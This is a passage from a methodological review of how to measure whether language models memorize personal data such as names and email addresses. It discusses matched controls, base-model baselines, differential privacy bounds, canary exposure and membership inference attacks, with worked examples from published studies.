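Using newcomers like John Smith as controls can exaggerate memorization, because their addresses can be harder to guess than the members' addresses. As a company grows, more of its new employees share a name with someone who already has the obvious address. Companies also change their address conventions, for instance after a merger. Researchers should therefore match controls to members on the form of the address and on how common and how long the name is. Length matters because a long or rare surname splits into more tokens, each of which the model can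 get wrong.

If the prompt leaves out the domain, the two groups also need a similar mix of common and rare domains, as the Hotmail addresses in the Enron tests showed. The simplest solution is to match each member with one control from the same domain. Where this is impossible, researchers can sort domains into sets by how often they occur and compare members with controls within each set.

Prompts for members and controls must have the same wording and include the same kinds of clues. If researchers try several wordings and keep the best result for each member, they must do the same for each control. Both groups must also get the same number of tries. When a model's probabilities are available, researchers can skip repeated sampling, because more tries with the same prompt raise everyone's chance of success but do not change the ranking.

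Enron has no new employees, so researchers have to invent control addresses or hold real ones out of training. Those who train their own models can leave out randomly chosen addresses, as Wei and colleagues did with invented biographies. For a model that is already trained, researchers could improve the decoys by matching the form of the real test addresses. If a fifth of the real addresses contain a middle initial that the prompt omits, a fifth of the decoys should too, with initials drawn at the same frequencies. Zhang and Mireshghallah could repeat their test with such decoys without training new models.

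Finally, researchers have to search the training data for each control, and an exact search is not enough. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as a member if the data contains a nearly identical one, judged for example by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other. This rule works badly for email addresses, because two people's addresses may differ by only one letter, as with ilse.varnholt and ilsa.varnholt, and one person may have addresses that differ by four characters, as with ilse.varnholt and ivarnholt.

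The search should therefore start from the person and cover every likely form of the address, including spellings such as "ilse dot varnholt at brackwater". It should also look for the person's name next to the employer's. If the developers have not published the training data, researchers can search web pages that existed before the training cutoff. They may still miss a few copies, but missed copies usually make the test more conservative.

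## Fine-tuned models compared with the model they started from

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts, such as a company's emails or a hospital's records. The obvious baseline for a fine-tuned model is the same model before it saw the private texts. If this base model already gives Ilse Varnholt's email address when asked, a correct answer after fine-tuning is weak evidence of a leak. The comparison takes little extra work because the researchers already have the base model. But fine-tuning on Brackwater's emails shows the model both Ilse's address and the format Brackwater uses for everyone's, so the fine-tuned model may still get her address right by guessing.

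### Court cases, emails and health reviews

Lukas and colleagues presented the best-known experiments of this kind at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023. They fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters, on facts from cases at the European Court of Human Rights, on Enron emails, and on Yelp reviews of doctors and other health services. Their main results concern people's names rather than addresses. Many names in the emails and reviews are first names only, which are easy to guess.

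The researchers set three tasks. In extraction, the model generates 15,000 texts from an empty prompt, and they look for names that also occur in the training data. Recall is the share of the training data's names that the model produces, and precision is the share of the names it produces that are in the training data. In reconstruction, the attacker has a training sentence with a name blanked out. The model generates candidate names, and the attacker picks the one that makes the whole sentence most probable. Inference works the same way, except that the attacker already has a list of candidates that includes the right name.

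The table gives the results for GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). The second figure in each cell is for a model fine-tuned with differential privacy, a method that adds noise during training.

| Task | Court cases | Enron emails | Health reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction, recall | 23.0% / 3.0% | 7.2% / 2.3% | 13.6% / 6.5% |
| Extraction, precision | 29.6% / 2.9% | 35.4% / 11.6% | 14.3% / 7.7% |
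| Reconstruction | 18.3% / 0.6% | 12.7% / 0.6% | 1.7% / 0.4% |
| Inference, 100 candidates | 70.1% / 8.3% | 50.5% / 3.8% | 28.3% / 4.3% |

The 3.0% recall for court cases is the source of the widely repeated claim that differential privacy reduces the leakage of personal data but about 3% still leaks.

### Discarding what the public model also produces

To account for guessing, Lukas and colleagues had the public GPT-2 write 50,000 texts and discarded every name that occurred in them. These texts came to about 13 million tokens, compared with about 4 million from each fine-tuned model. In the other two tasks, they dropped the cases that the model already got right before fine-tuning. They argue that any remaining leakage must come from the private data.

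The rule discards some real leaks. Lukas and colleagues concede that it would ignore a private record about a former president's illness, because the public model can produce the name. They say it would also ignore a record about an ordinary person who shares a name with a film star. Similarly, if the base model can guess Ilse's work address, the rule leaves it out of the count even if the fine-tuned model has memorized it.

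The rule also keeps many correct guesses. Without a prompt, the public GPT-2 model writes text like that found on the web, little of which resembles a court judgment. The fine-tuned model writes mostly about court cases, so its 4 million tokens probably contain far more of the names and forms of name typical of such cases. A larger sample from the public model does not make up for the difference in subject.

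For example, the court data refers to some people only by initials, such as J.D. There are only 676 possible pairs of letters, so a model that has learned to write names this way will often produce a pair that occurs in the data by chance. The public model rarely writes names this way, so the rule would leave many of these chance matches in the count.

Another option is to subtract the base model's success rate from the fine-tuned model's. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on medical and legal conversations containing invented personal details. They avoided real details from public collections such as the Enron corpus because the base model might already have seen them. Given only a person's name and 50 guesses, the base model found 7.9% of the email addresses in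 the medical data and the fine-tuned model found 15.9%, a gain of 8 points.

Subtracting the base model's success rate from the fine-tuned model's does not require discarding every address the base model can guess, but the gain still includes whatever the model learned about the format and about common answers. Furukawa and Oprea left New York and Los Angeles out of their test of home cities because the base model named them for almost everyone. Fine-tuning can teach a model to favor other cities in the same way. It raised the success rate for cities by 14.6 points when the prompt contained the person's own medical conversation with the personal details removed, and by 14.7 points when it contained the person's name and generic text in the style of the dataset. Since the person's own conversation did not increase the gain, the model may have learned only which cities are common in the data.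 The familiar style may also have helped it recall the right city.

### Fine-tuning on other people's records

To separate these explanations, researchers need a third model, fine-tuned on records from the same source about other people. Suppose the base model gets 2% of a group of Brackwater addresses right, a model fine-tuned only on colleagues' emails gets 40%, and a model fine-tuned on emails that include the group's own addresses gets 45%. Only 5 points of the 43-point gain over the base model depend on the tested people's own records, so comparing with the base model alone would overstate how much fine-tuning leaked. Wei and colleagues saw the same effect with their invented biographies.

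Lukas and colleagues had most of what this comparison requires. They split each dataset into two large halves, fine-tuned the tested models on the first half, and trained other models on the second half for a membership inference attack. They could have counted how many names from the first half appeared in the output of the models trained on the second half.

However, a random split would not be enough. Each record in the court data is a single fact, so records from the same case can end up in both halves with the same names in them. A name that occurs 30 times will almost certainly be in both. The researchers would have to keep all the records from each case in the same half, then leave out any names that still occur in both.

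### What differential privacy guarantees

During training, each example calls for a small change to the model's parameters. Differentially private training limits the size of each example's change and adds random noise to the total, so that no single example has much influence. The formal guarantee compares training with and without one record:

P(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without the record) + δ

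The outcome can be anything the trained model might do, and the inequality must also hold with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε means stricter privacy. Lukas and colleagues used ε = 8, which makes e^ε about 2,981. They set δ, a small allowance for failure, to 1 divided by the number of records.

This guarantee is more useful when the identifier is harder to guess. If a model trained without someone's record has a 1 in 10 million chance of guessing their phone number, adding the record can multiply that chance by at most 2,981, to about 0.03%. But if a model trained without Ilse's record has a 10% chance of printing her work address, multiplying by 2,981 gives a figure far above 100%, so the guarantee sets no useful limit.

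*Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) expresses this as a threshold. Ignoring δ, its formula implies that ε = 8 keeps the success rate of a single guess below 3% only if the best guess would otherwise be right at most about once in 100,000 tries. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) derives tighter limits from the exact noise used, but these also depend on the baseline. For a release of US census data with ε = 10.6, the paper calculates that an attacker's success rate could rise by up to 52 percentage points in the worst case. The rise is less than 0.001 points when the attacker is guessing whether someone has a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

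The guarantee also covers only one record at a time. If a name occurs in two records, the factor for removing both is e¹⁶, or about 9 million. Che and colleagues' baseline includes everything that the rest of the training data reveals. That means Brackwater's address convention, but also any other record that contains Ilse's address. A model could therefore memorize an address from dozens of emails without violating the guarantee for any one of them.

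So we can't tell from ε = 8 whether the 3% is leakage, because the guarantee could hold whether the model memorized those names or guessed them all.

### Is the 3% leakage or guessing?

The court data contains 16,133 different names. If Lukas and colleagues measured recall against all of them, a recall of 3% is about 480 names. The precision of 2.9% then implies that the private model produced roughly 16,500 different names, nearly all of them wrong. It would not be surprising if 480 of so many plausible names were right by chance. If the data contained 300 of the 676 possible pairs of initials and the model produced them all, those pairs alone would account for more than half of the correct names.

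Several other results fit guessing better than memorization:

- Without differential privacy, recall on the court cases rose from 9% for the smallest model to 23% for GPT-2 Large. With it, recall stayed at about 3% for all three sizes tested, although larger models usually memorize more.
- The private model trained on Enron emails produced real email addresses but no real phone numbers, even though the two are about equally long in tokens. The addresses typically resembled their owners' names.
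- For the private model, a membership inference attack did no better than chance at telling training sentences from others.

Repetition is the strongest argument for memorization. At least 90% of the names in the court data occur fewer than three times, yet the average is 4.66. The remaining names must therefore average about 29 occurrences or more, so the guarantee offers them practically no protection. The private models never produced a name that occurred only once. That fits memorization, but it also fits guessing, because common names and initials are more likely to occur repeatedly. The membership inference result is less informative about repeated names because it concerns single sentences.

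The inference task also suggests that the private model could single out the right name in some sentences, either because it had memorized the name or because the sentence contained a strong clue. The model picked the right name from 100 candidates 8.3% of the time, compared with about 1% for an attacker who ignored the sentence. Context could explain some of this difference, since a case about a prison in Ankara probably involves people with Turkish names. But if context only narrowed the list to a fixed share of the candidates, a list five times as long should have cut the success rate to a fifth, or 1.7%. With 500 candidates, the model still picked the right name 3.7% of the time.

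A later experiment with strings that are harder to guess suggests that memorization is less likely with differential privacy. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to the fine-tuning data of four models with about 1 to 2 billion parameters. Each string occurred between 1 and 50 times. Without differential privacy, two of the models reproduced every string that occurred 50 times. With differential privacy at ε = 5, none of the four reproduced any string in 9,600 attempts. No strings were reproduced in tests at ε = 8 with 1, 10 and 50 copies either. Limiting each example's influence without adding noise did not prevent extraction.

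Noor and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, and their private models learned less overall. One model's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 79% to 47%. Models trained with other methods might therefore memorize more. Still, if noise at this level stops models from reproducing an address they saw 50 times, most of the 480 names were probably guesses.

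Researchers could test this by fine-tuning another private model on different court cases and counting how many of the original names it produces. If it also produces about 3%, that figure is the guessing floor. Lukas and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on text in which software had replaced names with a placeholder, and its recall was 0%. But that model can't provide the floor, because it probably learned to write placeholders instead of names. When Furukawa and Oprea removed personal details in a similar way, more than a third of the medical answers that called for such details contained leftover placeholders.

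### When fine-tuning makes guesses worse

Fine-tuning can also reduce the number of correct guesses, and then the base model's score is too high a baseline. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, studied personal data that a model reads during fine-tuning but does not have to write. They used invented financial documents in seven languages, which the model learned to classify, and two sets of German hospital records. One of these sets contained 26,306 discharge summaries, and the model learned to write their follow-up plans. The researchers had removed all personal details from the plans. They tested for memorization by prefix completion, with 50-token prompts.

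On the financial documents, the success rate of Llama 3.2 1B rose from 10.0% to 11.3% after fine-tuning. A study that tested only the fine-tuned model would have reported the full 11.3% as a leak, almost nine times the increase of 1.3 percentage points. The number of correct names rose from 3,402 to 3,601, but the number of different names among them fell slightly, from 1,758 to 1,720. The documents often repeat stock names such as John Doe, which a model can guess without having read the documents.

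The discharge summaries gave a different result. The table shows correct answers, with the number of different identifiers in brackets. For the last two columns, the prompt also included the identifier's first character.

| Identifier | Base | Fine-tuned | Base, first character given | Fine-tuned, first character given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 25 (15) | 91 (15) |
| Dates | 1,339 (1,114) | 1,342 (1,076) | 1,460 (703) | 1,606 (724) |
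| Postcodes | 775 (19) | 30 (10) | 591 (10) | 0 (0) |
| Addresses | 33 (4) | 2 (2) | 37 (9) | 12 (4) |
| All types | 2,148 (1,138) | 1,378 (1,091) | 2,115 (739) | 1,709 (743) |

The base model had never seen these private records, yet it completed 775 postcodes. These included only 19 different codes, so the model was probably repeating a few common ones or copying them from the prompt. After fine-tuning, the number of completed postcodes fell to 30. Szep and colleagues explain that fine-tuning replaced the model's general tendencies with a clinical style. The model had also been trained to write text without personal details, and it produced placeholders more than twice as often as before.

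Subtracting the base model's rate would give a negative leakage rate, about −0.3 percentage points for all types together, but the fine-tuned model could still have memorized some of the data. If it could now guess only 10 of its 30 correct postcodes, the other 20 would be memorized, but the comparison with 775 would not reveal them. A model fine-tuned on other patients' summaries would be a fairer baseline because it would have learned the same style.

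### What one extra letter does to the baseline

Names are much easier to guess when the model is given the first character. With this clue, the base model's correct answers rose from 1 to 25, although it had memorized none of these records. The fine-tuned model's rose from 1 to 91. Memorization should be judged by comparing 91 with 25, because both models had the same clue. Comparing 91 with 1 would overstate memorization by including names the model could have guessed.

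The gap between 25 and 91 is larger than usual. Szep and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with four other random seeds, and those models got between 29 and 36 names right. Each of the five fine-tuned models got 12 to 15 different names right, compared with 15 for the base model, so the higher totals came from writing a few names more often.

The baseline rises further if any name in the dataset counts as a hit, whichever patient the prompt was about. With the ordinary prompts, the base model produced 719 different names from the discharge summaries. When the researchers told the models to recover the original text as accurately as possible, the base model produced 17,282 and the fine-tuned model produced 17,725. The base model was not trained on the records but still produced 97% as many names as the fine-tuned model, so nearly all of these hits could be common names or names copied from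 the prompt. Szep and colleagues instead take the higher numbers as a sign that ordinary prompts underestimate memorization.

Lukas and colleagues also counted a name as extracted if it appeared anywhere in the training data. Their prompts were empty, so the model had no names to copy from them, and the rate of hits without memorization was probably much lower than this one. The model could still get hits by guessing common names.

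## Planted secrets, where the odds of a guess are known

The guessing rates in the comparisons so far were all estimates, because nobody knows exactly how predictable a real person's name or address is. Canaries avoid this problem because they are planted strings that researchers draw at random, so the exact odds of guessing one are known. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method and the score that most later canary studies report.

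### Drawing, planting and ranking a number

Carlini and colleagues inserted the sentence "The random number is 281265017", whose nine digits were chosen at random, into five megabytes of financial news. They trained a small model, with about 600,000 parameters, to predict this text one character at a time. Then they ranked all one billion possible numbers by the probability the model assigned to the sentence containing each one. The planted number came first, about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, 281265117, which differs from it by one digit.

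The score, exposure, converts the rank into bits:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

With a billion candidates, the top rank gives the maximum exposure, 29.9 bits. Each time the rank doubles, exposure falls by one bit.

Because the number was drawn at random, it is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to N if the model memorized nothing about it, where N is the number of candidates. An exposure of at least e bits means a rank of N ÷ 2ᵉ or better, and a fraction 2⁻ᵉ of all ranks meet that condition. So the baseline chance of reaching an exposure of e bits or more without memorization is 2⁻ᵉ.

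| Rank among a billion | Exposure | Chance of ranking this high without memorization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1,000 | 19.9 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 million | 10.0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 250 million | 2.0 | 1 in 4 |
| 500 million | 1.0 | 1 in 2 |

This holds even if the model is more likely to produce some numbers than others. If 123456789 appears often in the training data, the model will rank it near the top, but a random draw is no more likely to land on that number than on any other. The researchers therefore don't need to know which numbers the model tends to produce.

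A canary can have an exposure above zero even if the model has not memorized it. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) calculates that unmemorized canaries have a median exposure of 1 and a mean of about 1.44, with a quarter above 2. When many canaries are tested, a few will score higher by chance. Among 100 unmemorized canaries, the chance that at least one reaches an exposure of 7 is about 54%.

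Jagielski also connects exposure to ε, the privacy parameter from the previous section. If the median exposure is e, ε must be at least ln 2 × (e − 1), divided by the number of times each canary was in the data. Suppose researchers plant canaries 16 times each and most of them rank first among 10,000 candidates. The median exposure is 13.3, so the lower bound on ε is 8.5 for all 16 copies together but only 0.53 per copy. Even this result is compatible with a guarantee of ε = 1 per record.

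A number can rank high without the model printing it. After "The random number is", the most probable first digit in the experiment was 0, so greedy decoding would have been wrong from the first digit. Carlini and colleagues wrote a program that searches the most probable partial numbers first, and it found a fully memorized canary after about 100,000 queries instead of a billion. Across many models, the search always succeeded when the exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. These exposures can exceed the maximum of 29.9 because the researchers estimated them from a curve fitted to the candidates' scores. The curve continues past the maximum when the canary leads by a wide margin.

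They also tested Smart Compose, Google's feature for completing sentences in emails, whose model was trained on the emails of millions of users. A canary made of random words reached an exposure of only 10 after 10,000 copies were inserted among a billion training sequences. An exposure at least that high would occur by chance about once in 1,000 tries, so the model had probably retained something, but far too little for the search program to find the phrase.

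### Real secrets in Enron emails

Carlini and colleagues then looked for secrets that nobody had planted. Some Enron employees had sent credit card and social security numbers by email. The researchers trained a separate model on each of these employees' sent emails and measured the exposure of the numbers in them.

| Secret | Exposure | Found by the search program |
|---|---|---|
| Six social security numbers | 10, 13, 13, 16, 22, 32 | The one with 32 |
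| Four credit card numbers | 29, 36, 48, 52 | The ones with 48 and 52 |

They describe all ten as heavily memorized, but real numbers have structure that can help a model guess them. If the numbers had been drawn at random, the conclusion would be safe, since even an exposure of 10 would have a chance of less than 1 in 1,000. At the time, however, the first three digits of a social security number depended on where the person had applied for it, so members of one family often shared them. If an employee's mail contained two relatives' numbers, a model could learn the three digits from one and apply them to the other, which would add about 10 bits to the second number's exposure.

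The first six digits of a card number identify the issuer, so a model that had learned them from another card by the same issuer would gain about 20 bits.

These allowances are generous, because they assume that every number had a companion with the same opening digits. Six of the ten secrets are still convincing. The card number with an exposure of 29 would score that high by chance only 1 time in 500, and the social security number with an exposure of 22 about 1 time in 4,000. The other four, with exposures from 10 to 16, are individually much weaker evidence than the formula suggests. To get a fair baseline for them, the researchers could retrain each model without the messages that contain the number and measure its exposure again.

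With email addresses, the choice of candidates matters even more. The local part of Ilse Varnholt's address, ilse.varnholt, is one of about 95 million billion possible 12-letter strings, ignoring the dot. A model that had never seen the address but followed the usual conventions would rank it among the top few, giving an exposure of more than 50 bits entirely from guessing. Carlini and colleagues warn that the comparison is fair only if the alternatives are chosen similarly. For Ilse, those are the ten or so arrangements of her name, which limit the exposure to 3.3 bits. Even then, the formula for chance does not apply, because Brackwater did not pick her arrangement at random.

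### Invented people in larger models

Wei and colleagues planted invented biographies in their Hubble models, extending the canary method to models with up to 8 billion parameters and to several kinds of personal data at once. Each biography gives a nationality, birthplace, birth date, university, occupation, email address and a long random ID. The researchers drew some of these facts independently and chose others to fit together, so an invented American has a plausible American name, birthplace and university.

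They asked the model for one missing fact at a time. The easiest prompts contained the rest of the biography, and the hardest contained only the name. The model either wrote the answer or chose from ten candidates (15 for email addresses) by giving one a higher probability than the others.

Given the most context, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens was right nearly 100% of the time for biographies that occurred 16 times. Given only the name, it was much less accurate. A model of the same size trained on 500 billion tokens needed more copies to reach the same accuracy. This fits the weak result for Smart Compose, since the same number of copies has less effect in a larger collection.

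Models trained without the biographies could sometimes guess a nationality from the name alone, and extra context makes guessing easier. Dora Sloan, one of the invented people, was born in Phoenix, Arizona, so a model given her birthplace can choose the United States without having memorized her biography. For a random birth date or ID, a model that hasn't memorized the answer will choose correctly only one time in ten on average. Average accuracy across all the facts can't be near 100% unless accuracy on the random ones is too, so guessing can't explain the result at 16 copies. If the average were lower, researchers would have to compare each type of fact with its own baseline.

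Email addresses are harder to judge. The larger-data model chose the right one for 86% of the most often repeated biographies. Wei and colleagues generated the wrong candidates by a rule that kept most of the right address's characters. If all 15 candidates were equally plausible, a guess would be right 6.7% of the time, and the normalized excess, the estimated share that the model memorized, would be 85%. But changing a few characters of a natural-looking address can make it look odd, and a model might rule out the odd ones without having memorized the right one. If it could get 50% right this way, the normalized excess would still be 72%.

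The model's success with the random IDs depended on the form of the question. It could pick the right ID from ten candidates, and could write it out when given the full text that preceded it in the biography. When given only the name, it wrote a general remark about the person instead. A random ID makes a good canary because it is almost impossible to guess, so a single ID written out correctly would be near-certain proof of memorization. Multiple choice detects weaker traces of memorization but loses most of this advantage, because a guess among ten candidates is right one time in ten.

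Wei and colleagues also planted conversations in which one speaker had a randomly assigned username, such as FloodBassoon371. They kept a short description of each speaker's personality out of the training data. The model did best on conversations that occurred 64 times, matching 34% of the descriptions to the right username out of ten. Because the usernames were random, chance is 10%, and the normalized excess is 27%. When given a username and asked to choose the description, the model did little better than chance.

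### True facts ranked against alternatives

Researchers can't assign facts to real people at random, but they can still use the ranking step. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) tests whether a model gives a true statement about a person a better score than the same statement with other values. The test is meant to help people find out what a model has stored about them before they ask for that information to be deleted.

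The alternatives come from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each type of fact, Staufer drew 100 values at random from other people's entries. If the question is someone's occupation, the true answer competes with values such as nurse and carpenter. The score has two corrections for guessing:

gain = log P(statement with the person's name) − log P(statement with "this person")

score = gain for the real name − average gain for similar-looking names

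The first line removes values that are likely for anyone. The second is meant to remove what a name alone suggests, using scrambled versions of the name, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe". If the true value then has the highest score, Staufer counts the fact as memorized.

The test covered the occupation, language, birthplace, gender and citizenship of 100 well-known people and 100 lesser-known ones. Llama 3.1 8B had an average memorization rate of 38.8% for the well-known people and 22.4% for the lesser-known ones.

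The true value would come first about 1% of the time by chance if all the values were equally plausible, but they aren't, and the corrections are unlikely to make them so. "Jane" suggests a woman and probably an English speaker, while "Enaj" suggests neither, so subtracting the score for "Enaj" doesn't remove the effect of that clue. Staufer acknowledges that the alternatives may not be equally difficult. Running the same test on invented people with ordinary names would show how often a plausible value comes first without memorization.

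The 16-point gap between the two groups is better evidence than either rate alone, provided that the facts about both groups are about equally easy to guess. Staufer phrased each fact in 11 ways, and if one success among the 11 counts as a success for that fact, the rate for well-known people rises above 80%, but 11 attempts would also raise the success rate of guessing.

Drawing alternative email addresses from other people would be useless because, as in *ProPILE*, usually only the true address would contain the person's name.

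### What a random secret leaves open

A canary with high exposure shows that the model memorized that canary. It doesn't show how readily the model memorizes a real address, which recent experiments suggest depends heavily on circumstances.

In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on canaries that paired a person with a random code. In one experiment, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, learned to sort bank customers' questions by topic. Some training examples also contained an invented customer's name and a four-digit reference number, which the model had to include in its answer. In one version, the question included the number. In the other, the question had a placeholder instead, so the model could get the number right only by associating it with the rest of the text.

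When the number was missing from the question, the median exposure reached the maximum of 13.3 by 16 copies. When the question included it, the median stayed below 1.2 even after 64 copies, which is about what chance produces. The model had learned to copy the number from the question, so it could answer without memorizing it. When the researchers put a different number in the question, the model copied that one every time.

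Work addresses probably fall in between. In an email thread, Ilse's address may already appear in an earlier header, so the model can copy it during training too. On a staff page, the model can work out most of the address from her name. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested a similar situation by putting the code in the question but in another form, such as a binary number. The model could then work out the answer but not simply copy it, and the exposure generally lay between the two extremes. If the same holds for names and addresses, a random number will overstate how readily a model memorizes ilse.varnholt. This is only an analogy, though, because the model in these experiments was trained to predict only the answers, while a model in its initial training learns to predict all of the text.

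The kind of random string also affects how easily a model memorizes it. Carlini and colleagues found that a character-level model memorized random digits more easily than random words. They recommend using very unusual canaries to estimate worst-case memorization, and canaries that resemble the rest of the data to estimate something closer to the average.

A canary's exposure also depends on when its copies appear in training and how often other canaries occur. Schwarzschild and colleagues planted the same canaries eight times each in the training data for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model. The median exposure was 3.26 when the copies came in the first fifth of training and 6.80 when they came in the last fifth. With GPT-OSS-20B, canaries that occurred four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when all the others did too, but reached the maximum of 13.3 when others occurred more often. Adding canaries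 to get a fuller picture can therefore change the results for the ones already there.

Wei and colleagues found very little interference of this kind between different types of planted text, such as biographies and book passages, but they did not test whether some biographies affected the memorization of others.

None of this affects the baseline. A number that the researchers drew but never planted would still have a median exposure of 1, whatever else was in the data. But the rate of memorization doesn't carry over from canaries to real data. If a model memorizes half of the canaries that occur eight times, we can't conclude that it memorized half of the real addresses that occur eight times.

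Real addresses also rarely repeat in identical text. Wei and colleagues trained another 8-billion-parameter model on reworded biographies instead of exact copies. Given the most context, its accuracy was 89%, compared with 100% for the model trained on exact copies. Given only the name, it did better than the exact-copy model on biographies that were repeated often. Tests with exact copies may therefore understate how well a name query works for someone whose address appears in many different texts.

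### A canary in the form of a work address

An invented person's email address is not always a good canary, because a model may be able to guess it. *LACUNA* (2026), which tests methods for removing personal data from models, plants 1,200 invented profiles and classifies the email address as one of the more predictable fields. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), a fine-tuned model reproduced 86–87% of the email addresses in 100 invented records. If those addresses can be derived from the names, the model could have guessed some of them.

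The same records also contained a phone number and an account ID, and the model reproduced the email address, phone number and ID for 77–79% of the people. If the IDs are random, the model must have memorized those records. Guessing could then explain at most ten percentage points of the email rate.

A better design would choose the format of each address at random. Researchers could invent 1,000 employees of Brackwater and assign each person one of the ten arrangements of a two-part name that Huang and colleagues listed. Ilse's address might use varnholt.ilse, and the next person's might use an initial and a surname. After planting a short text about each employee, the researchers would give the model a name and have it rank the ten possible addresses.

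Without memorization, the expected score is exactly 10%, however strongly the model prefers firstname.lastname. A model that always chose that format would be right for the roughly 100 people who happened to get it. Guessing alone would usually produce between 81 and 119 correct answers. If the model got 250 right, the normalized excess would be 15/90, or 17%, so it would have memorized about 170 of the addresses.

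Each address carries only 3.3 bits, so a single correct answer is very weak evidence of memorization. One canary in *Unmasking the Secret Code* places a random four-digit code next to the name-based address of an invented person, Noel Adler. This gives 13.3 bits per person, but it measures memorization of the code, not the address. Adding the digits to the address itself would give 16.6 bits for the whole address but make it unlike most work addresses. For natural addresses, researchers can only estimate memorization across groups.

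Completely random formats are also unnatural, because most companies have a convention. The researchers could give 80% of the addresses the firstname.lastname format and split the rest evenly among the other nine formats. A model that had learned only the convention would get about 800 of the 1,000 right. For the 200 exceptions, the researchers would rank only the nine unconventional formats, and the correct one would come first by chance one time in nine.

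They should also invent a second group of employees in the same way and leave them out of the training data. For people with conventional addresses, the difference in probability between the two groups would show how much planting an address raises its probability beyond what the convention predicts. Making the same comparison for the exceptions would show whether the model memorizes unpredictable addresses more readily than predictable ones.

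## Membership inference and its false positives

Membership inference tests whether a record the tester already holds, such as a web page with Ilse Varnholt's address, was in the training data. Unlike canaries, which researchers must plant before training, it works on a finished model, as long as the tester can read the probabilities the model assigns to tokens.

Because the tester supplies the address, the right baseline is the false-positive rate, the share of non-members that the test wrongly flags as members, rather than a guesser's success rate. A test that flagged 1% of all records at random would flag 1% of the members and 1% of the non-members. A test gets information about membership from the model only if its true-positive rate, the share of members it flags, is higher than its false-positive rate.

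### How the attacks score a record

An attack gives each record a score and flags the records that pass a threshold. The simplest score is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text:

loss = −(log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + … + log P(token n)) ÷ n

Training lowers the loss on the training data, so a low loss counts as evidence of membership. But predictable text has a low loss too. In the earlier example, the seven tokens of Ilse's address had a joint probability of 0.26, which gives a loss of about 0.19 per token (with natural logarithms). A model that had never seen her address but followed the company's convention would have just as low a loss. A phone number the model had seen but only half memorized could easily have a higher loss.

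A second kind of attack compares the tested model with a reference model:

score = log P(record | tested model) − log P(record | reference model)

This cancels out whatever makes the text predictable to both models. If the reference model gives Ilse's address a probability of 0.25, the score is close to zero. But suppose the tested model learned Brackwater's convention from two hundred colleagues' addresses, and the reference model had none of them in its training data. If the reference model gives her address a probability of 0.02, the tested model's probability is 13 times as high, although neither model was trained on her address.

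A third kind of attack compares the record with slightly altered copies, called neighbours. If the model assigns the original a clearly higher probability, this counts as a sign of membership. Names and addresses complicate the comparison. Replacing "varnholt" in the address but not in the preceding sentence makes the address improbable, whether or not the model was trained on the original. A fair neighbour would change both, giving another person's name followed by that person's address, much like a matched control.

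Some attacks look only at tokens that are hard to predict. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) attacks fine-tuned models, using the base model as the reference, and concentrates on tokens where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. Where the prediction is right, both models usually give the token a high probability, so comparing them reveals little. Ilse's address has no wrongly predicted tokens, because each of its seven tokens has a probability above one half. In an address like ilse.varnholt7, the model would probably predict the 7 wrongly.

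### Why average accuracy is misleading

Researchers often summarize an attack by its AUC (also written AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argue that such averages don't measure what matters for privacy. They compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about everyone. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is a real threat. They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.

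In one test on an image classifier, the loss attack was right about 60% of the time on a pool where half the images were members. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack was most confident of membership, only 48% were members. Nearly all of its success came from recognizing non-members, since an image with a very high loss was almost certainly not in the training data. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified no members.

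### The likelihood ratio attack

The loss attack fails because it applies one threshold to every record, however easy or hard the record is to predict. Carlini and colleagues' likelihood ratio attack instead estimates what the model's confidence in each record would be with and without that record in the training data.

1. Train many models on random halves of a pool of data, so that about half of them have the record in their training data.
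2. Find the probability p that each model gives the record, and convert it to log(p ÷ (1 − p)). The converted values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Fit one bell curve to the values from models trained with the record, and another to the values from models trained without it.
4. Compute the same value for the tested model, and divide the height of the "with" curve at that point by the height of the "without" curve.

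A ratio well above 1 suggests that the record was in the training data. A version that uses less compute trains only models without the record, then checks whether the tested model's confidence is unusually high compared with theirs.

The invented figures below show how the attack treats a guessable address. Each average is the probability at the centre of the fitted curve. The curves have a standard deviation of 0.4 for the first address and 1 for the second.

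| Address | Average without the record | Average with the record | Tested model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ilse.varnholt | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.256 | 0.8 |
| ilse.varnholt7 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.30 | About 80 million |

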